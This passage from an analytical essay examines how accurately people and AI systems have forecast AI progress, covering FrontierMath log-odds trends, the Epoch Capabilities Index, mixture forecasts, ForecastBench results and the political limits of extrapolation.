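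Some overestimates were just early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. Nine months after the deadline, an OpenAI system solved one. McLau's forecast was much closer than that of the researchers who expected such a result in 2054.

State of AI Report's *Predictions*, part of an investment firm's annual review, counts 33 of its 69 forecasts as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, and also attributes the misses to timing more than direction. One miss was a 2023 forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. Attributing misses to timing is generous, though, because almost any forecast of more progress can pass as right about the direction if there is no limit on how late the event can be.

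### Explanations that need no bias

Ten wrong forecasts are not ten separate pieces of evidence if they have the same cause. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they carry about as much information as

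n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8. With 0.8, they are worth 1.2.

Most of the underestimates of AI test performance stem from two developments, chain-of-thought prompting around 2022 and reasoning models from late 2024. If a surprise is equally likely to be good or bad, two surprises have a one-in-four chance of both being good. So the long list of underestimates is fairly weak evidence that forecasters are biased.

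The Metaculus tournament is some evidence that the errors don't all come from one or two surprises. Its biggest misses were about hardware, economic indicators and benchmarks for text and images, and Open Philanthropy found no obvious common cause. None of them came from a paper that appeared just before the deadline, as Minerva did. The analysis also found a statistically significant gap between benchmarks and most other subjects, but it treated every question as independent. If the errors on benchmarks were related, the gap is less significant than the analysis found.

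Records are also hard to forecast because a record is the best of many attempts. If ten teams enter systems whose scores vary randomly around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will score about 58% on average. With 100 teams, the best will score about 63% on average, although the typical system is no better. A forecaster who estimates what a good model will score without considering the number of teams will guess too low.

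This effect is too small to explain the largest errors. The forecast for MATH missed by 37.6 points, or 7.5 standard deviations in this example, and no realistic number of teams would produce that. Forecasters who extend a line through past records have already allowed for most of the effect, unless the number of attempts is growing. The effect can also work in reverse, when a record doesn't improve because few people enter, as may have happened for robustness.

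The choice of tests probably matters more. Researchers usually publish a benchmark because current models do badly on it, and some of those low scores have easily fixed causes, such as an unfamiliar format. Developers then start working on the benchmark. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster could therefore judge AI's general progress correctly and still underestimate progress on a new benchmark.

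I find this the most convincing explanation because it accounts for cases that a general bias towards caution does not. If it is right, forecasters should do worst on new tests that developers care about, such as MATH in 2021. They should do better on older tests, and may expect too much progress on tests that companies have little reason to work on, such as adversarial CIFAR-10. But it can't explain why researchers put the solution of a famous open problem three decades away, since nobody chose the Millennium problems to be hard for AI.

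The forecasters were also selected groups, including the AI experts who chose to enter the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest followers who answered its survey. AI Digest's respondents predicted a far larger share of the actual gains than the Hypermind crowd had on MATH, but the two groups were mostly different people answering different questions, so the improvement doesn't show that forecasters had learned from their mistakes.

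### Who was more accurate

Expertise improved forecasts of AI benchmarks in 2022, but across all subjects the Forecasting Research Institute found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Specialists may expect more from their own field, though the evidence is mixed. Virologists were the most optimistic about how many novices would learn laboratory work and were the furthest off, but the thousands of AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected far too little from AI in mathematics.

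A good forecasting record has helped in some cases. Superforecasters came closest in the laboratory trial, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The earlier Metaculus series, which used the site's top forecasters alongside AI safety experts, had an average log score of 1.77 on questions with numerical answers. The later tournament, which was open to everyone and paid prizes, had an average of 0.70. The questions were different and the first series had only 11 numerical ones, so the gap may have little to do with who took part. Within the tournament, Open Philanthropy found that neither a larger crowd nor a shorter horizon made forecasts more accurate.

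Respondents' timelines didn't predict their accuracy in AI Digest's survey. Members of the AI Futures Project mostly had short timelines and ranked well, but they did so partly by expecting a smaller rise in public concern, not by always expecting more.

Knowing which group a forecaster belongs to may not help much, because people within each group disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. Sarma and colleagues found that specialists with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

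## What better forecasting would require

One simple remedy is to extend trends in log-odds, which avoids treating every percentage point as an equal amount of progress. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much this helps and what it leaves unsolved.

### Extending the trend on FrontierMath

A forecast that extends the 2025 trend on FrontierMath depends on the starting score. The record was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, a gain of 3.52 in log-odds (from −3.89 to −0.38). Nine more months at that pace would have added 2.64, bringing the record to 2.26, or 91%. But o3 had already scored 24% (−1.15) before 2025 began. Measured from there, the year's gain was only 0.78, and the same calculation gives 55%. The table adds a third starting point, Epoch AI's own score for o3, and shows what a straight line in percentage points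 would have given.

| Score at the start of 2025 | Forecast for September 2026, in percentage points | Forecast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the record before o3 | 70% | 91% |
| 18.7%, Epoch AI's score for o3 | 57% | 61% |
| 24%, OpenAI's score for o3 | 53% | 55% |

The record reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, but on a different version of the test, which weakens its apparent support for log-odds and the 2% starting point. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that on 12 June the group corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five. The errors had affected 42% of the problems, and all scores are higher on the new version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The two oldest scores come from an even earlier set of problems. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) dates the old version's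 290 private problems to 28 February 2025, two months after o3's announcement.

If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was 58%, so a model that scored 40.7% had solved 70% of the sound problems. Dividing all the old scores by 0.58 gives a rough correction, and repeating the log-odds calculation with the corrected scores produces forecasts of 98%, 89% and 85% for the three starting points. The highest and lowest forecasts now differ by 13 points instead of 36, and the actual result of 94% lies between them.

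This adjustment probably raises scores a little too much. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The adjustment raises that to 86%, almost the same as the 87% scored on the new version by Claude Fable 5, a stronger model on the Epoch index. No one could have made the adjustment at the end of 2025 anyway, because Epoch AI had not yet found the errors.

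GPT-5.4 Pro's score is also a cleaner check because it comes from the same version as the 40.7%. For early March, the log-odds trend predicted 56% starting from the 2% score and 44% starting from o3's 24%. The actual score was halfway between them. A straight line in percentage points would have predicted about 47% and 44%, both too low.

A question about a benchmark should therefore name the version and state what happens if its maintainers change it. It may also need to specify which problems count. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 old problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using only the 53 problems to resolve a question would remove any doubt about leaked answers, but the score would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

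### One scale from many tests

Two scores on one benchmark are weak evidence of a trend, and few benchmarks last long enough to provide many more. A combined scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. In its formula, the log-odds of a score equal a(C − D), where a is the benchmark's slope, C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty.

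Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Since 88% is 2 in log-odds and 12% is −2, B is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 2 units below the hard one. If model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, it is 4 units more capable than A, although no benchmark tested both.

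Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is about a fifth of the possible pairs, so the fit depends on different benchmarks having some models in common. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by assigning values to two models. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates a range of plausible values for each model. It excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability.

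To forecast one benchmark, a forecaster extends the trend in the capability index and then converts the result into a score on that benchmark. Epoch AI gives an example in which ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model at 150 on the index should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. If the best models are at 150 and gain 14 points in a year, they should then score 98% and 82%.

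Extending the index's trend has worked fairly well so far. Ho and colleagues' trend line from September 2024 was only slightly too low, and a later check gives a similar result. The record was 155.1 in December 2025. At the pace since April 2024, 15.5 points a year, it would reach about 167 by mid-September 2026. At the older pace of 8.3 points a year, it would reach about 161. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

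The pair of lines that did best in Epoch AI's comparison of curves is less useful for predicting a change in the trend, because a forecaster could draw the line for reasoning models only after several of those models had come out.

In early 2025, researchers forecast in two steps how well AI agents would do on benchmarks. They predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then its benchmark score from that ability. This method did best of the six they tested on 38 models. It worked about equally well whether they measured ability with a single score summarizing results on other benchmarks or with a rating based on people's choices between pairs of answers.

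One statistical forecast for SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 55% for agents with a simple set-up and 85% for agents tuned to get the most out of a model. The record was 80.9%, so the higher figure was about 4 points too high, while the median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 7 points too high. One benchmark isn't enough to show that statistical methods beat people. Faulty problems matter most near the top of a benchmark's score range, so a curve fitted to lower scores would not reveal them.

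Combined scales are least reliable for new benchmarks, where forecasters have also made some of their largest mistakes. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet. Overestimating the difficulty makes the forecast score too low.

New data and methods can also change old scores. Epoch AI's November newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169, up from 166 in September, after a change to the index's statistical method. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was 8 points above September's record, but about 3 of those points came from re-estimation. This weakens the case that progress had sped up again.

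Converting the index into other measures adds more error. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. The record score rose 24 points between GPT-5 and November 2026. At that rate, the time horizon would have doubled 4.8 times, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 64 hours, but the longest METR measured was 27 hours. The comparison is rough because both groups had changed their methods in the meantime.

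In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, Lewis doubts that the two measures support each other at all. Researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the acceleration that both measures showed in 2024 could be a shared measurement error. This is a good reason not to treat them as independent confirmation that AI in general sped up. It matters less for a question about the index itself, because Epoch AI's published score determines the answer.

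### Giving a turn its own probability

A single trend line does not allow for a change of speed. In a mixture forecast, the forecaster describes several paths, gives each a probability and combines them. The table applies this method to the Epoch index, starting from 174.

| Path | Points per year | Probability | Expected score after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 6 | 10% | 180 |
| The trend continues | 14 | 70% | 188 |
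| Progress speeds up | 28 | 20% | 202 |

The rates of 6 and 14 are those Epoch AI found for models without reasoning and for record-setting reasoning models, and 28 is double the current rate. The probabilities are invented. Suppose that the result on each path varies around its expected score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance of a score above 195 is then

0.10 × 0% + 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 99% = 20.5%.

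A forecaster who considered only the current trend would put it at 1%. Yet the two forecasters' medians would be almost the same, at 188.5 for the mixture and 188 for the single trend. An organiser who published only medians would hide that only one forecaster took a change in the trend seriously.

The mixture does slightly worse than the single trend if nothing changes. On whether the score will pass 195, the mixture gets a Brier score of 0.04 if the answer is no, while the single trend gets almost 0. If the answer is yes, the mixture gets 0.63 and the single trend gets 0.98.

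Choosing the probabilities is the hardest part. Epoch AI's data show one clear change of speed in the four years to December 2025. If changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%. But with only one event to estimate from, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 75%. That event was a speed-up, but a single case gives almost no information about the direction of future changes.

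A mixture also shows how much a forecaster should update on new results. After six months, the slowdown, current-trend and speed-up paths lead to scores of 177, 181 and 188. If the score is 186, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a speed-up from 20% to 48%. If it is 178, the probability of a slowdown rises only from 10% to 18%. A slowdown takes longer to confirm in this example because its path stays closer to the current trend.

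Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should prompt a rethink, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own. They also want several indicators tracked in real time to detect sudden breaks. Several are needed because any one can mislead, as the false alarms from Ho and colleagues' detector show.

### Questions with answers that can fall

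Forecasters could show that they foresaw a decline if some questions followed a single line of models instead of all asking about record scores. In Epoch AI's index data up to July 2026, companies updated a model but kept its name in 18 cases, and four of those updates scored lower than the previous version. GPT-4's score fell from 126.2 in March 2023 to 121.9 that June. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 144.6 in March 2025 to 143.0 in May, then rose to 145.8 in June.

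The uncertainty intervals overlap in all four cases, so some of the falls may be noise. A forecaster can still start from about a one-in-five chance that a model's next update will score lower.

An average can fall too. Suppose the best models of five companies score 60%, 58%, 55%, 50% and 42%, an average of 53%. Six months later they score 61%, 54%, 52%, 49% and 41%. The record has risen by a point, but the average has fallen to 51.4%.

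Organisers can test for inverse scaling by asking forecasters whether the largest model in a named family will score below the smallest on a particular task. They could also ask separately about the easiest and hardest problems, as in Wu and Lo's method for U-shaped trends, because scores on the hard ones may change direction first. They need to fix the model version, prompts, tools and tester for each question. Otherwise, a change in the set-up could look like a change in the model.

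Forecasting questions about the speed of progress need to compare long intervals. The scores of recent leading models on the Epoch index have a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between two successive gains has an error of about 5. If the current speed doubled, a half-year's gain would grow by 7 points, which is too little to stand out clearly. If the question compared successive years instead, the gain would grow by 14 points.

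Sarma and colleagues favour private test sets with strict limits on access and benchmarks that replace their questions every month. New questions keep the answers out of training data, but a lower score may then only mean that the new batch is harder. Testers could check for this by keeping some old questions in each batch, or by running an unchanged older model on the old and new batches.

### AI forecasters

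AI systems can now do some of the forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software generates dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics, and the institute takes market questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

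The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no named system had done before. In a preliminary ranking on dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

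The institute tested whether each system might be as accurate overall as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, about 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. So if Google DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind about 14% of the time. That is too often to rule out equal accuracy, but a small real gap would produce similar numbers. The evidence for parity is stronger for Cassi AI than for the others.

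The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, mainly objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and the company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism is sound because the institute compared AI with only one way of using superforecasters, and probably not the best one.

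Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, look as easy to research as the dataset questions. The company says its clients ask about unusual political events on which there is little data.

Copying market prices may be a more serious problem. In earlier work by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market price will be about as accurate as the market, but it can't predict a turn that traders have missed. Good Judgment argues that nobody has checked how much the current leaders copy the market.

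The company also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI had dipped below 90%. The Brier scores of those forecasts differ by only about 0.02, so a single decision shows very little about who is better.

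Most of this dispute is about events outside AI. Even if AI systems clearly matched human forecasters on share prices and interest rates, that would not show that they can predict when AI progress will speed up or stall.

More capable models can be worse at some forecasts of this kind. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, researchers asked models of different strengths to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing. The first test used a strategy game in which computer players build empires. Models gave five percentiles for each forecast, from the 10th to the 90th, and the researchers scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score.

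At the shortest forecasting distance in the game, models with higher Epoch index scores made better forecasts, with a correlation of 0.67. At the longest, the correlation was −0.42. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them, the correlation was −0.62. When growth was linear and followed by a similar drop, it was +0.61, so sudden drops alone didn't make the stronger models forecast worse. Those models detected exponential growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their forecast distributions far above the eventual result.

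The researchers found the same pattern in real data on house prices, hyperinflation and Covid-19. The measles data are the best evidence, because the researchers used every suitable season from 1928 to 1962 instead of picking outbreaks that ended abruptly. The correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for those 20 weeks ahead.

A yes-or-no score can miss this failure. Suppose the result is 80, and two forecasters each gave 80 a 70% chance and 200 a 20% chance. One put the remaining 10% on 300, and the other put it on 3,000. Both therefore gave a 30% chance that the result would exceed 100, and both get a Brier score of 0.09. Their continuous scores are about 12 and 39, where lower is better. At the distance where more capable models did worse on the continuous score in the game, they did better on the Brier score.

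Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. It reversed the pattern for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might end Brazil's inflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

The strongest model in the study scored about 155 on the index, well below the best models of late 2026, so the pattern may not hold for newer models. But AI companies' revenue and AI time horizons have also grown exponentially, and both could slow abruptly. Anyone who uses an AI system to forecast these trends should ask for a full distribution and score its upper end. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions of this type to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

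### Politics and economics

Even a perfect extrapolation does not account for the causes that sustain a trend. Ho and colleagues warn that their straight-line forecast would be too high if growth in computing power slowed, and too low if AI began to speed up AI research. Companies' budgets and governments' decisions affect whether either happens.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that such influences will matter increasingly and that forecasters are much worse at predicting them. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots turning into agents and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, neither of which happened as described. *AI 2027* was roughly on track about technology but wrongly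 predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

Two scenarios from overlapping teams are a small sample, but AI Digest's survey shows a similar split. Its respondents were mostly close on benchmarks and far off on revenue and public concern. Epoch AI suggests this is partly because good data on AI's effects outside the laboratory is scarce, and that collecting more would improve forecasts. More data should help with gradual changes such as adoption, but it would help less with Nardo's examples, which include whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI and whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt chip supplies.

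Conditional questions can separate the technical and political parts of a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how AI progress would change under different policies or levels of investment. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown has an 8% chance without binding limits on AI development and a 60% chance with them. If limits are 10% likely, the overall chance of a slowdown is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 13%. If they are 30% likely, it is about 24%. Past benchmark scores can help estimate the 8%, but they are almost no help in predicting whether governments will impose limits.
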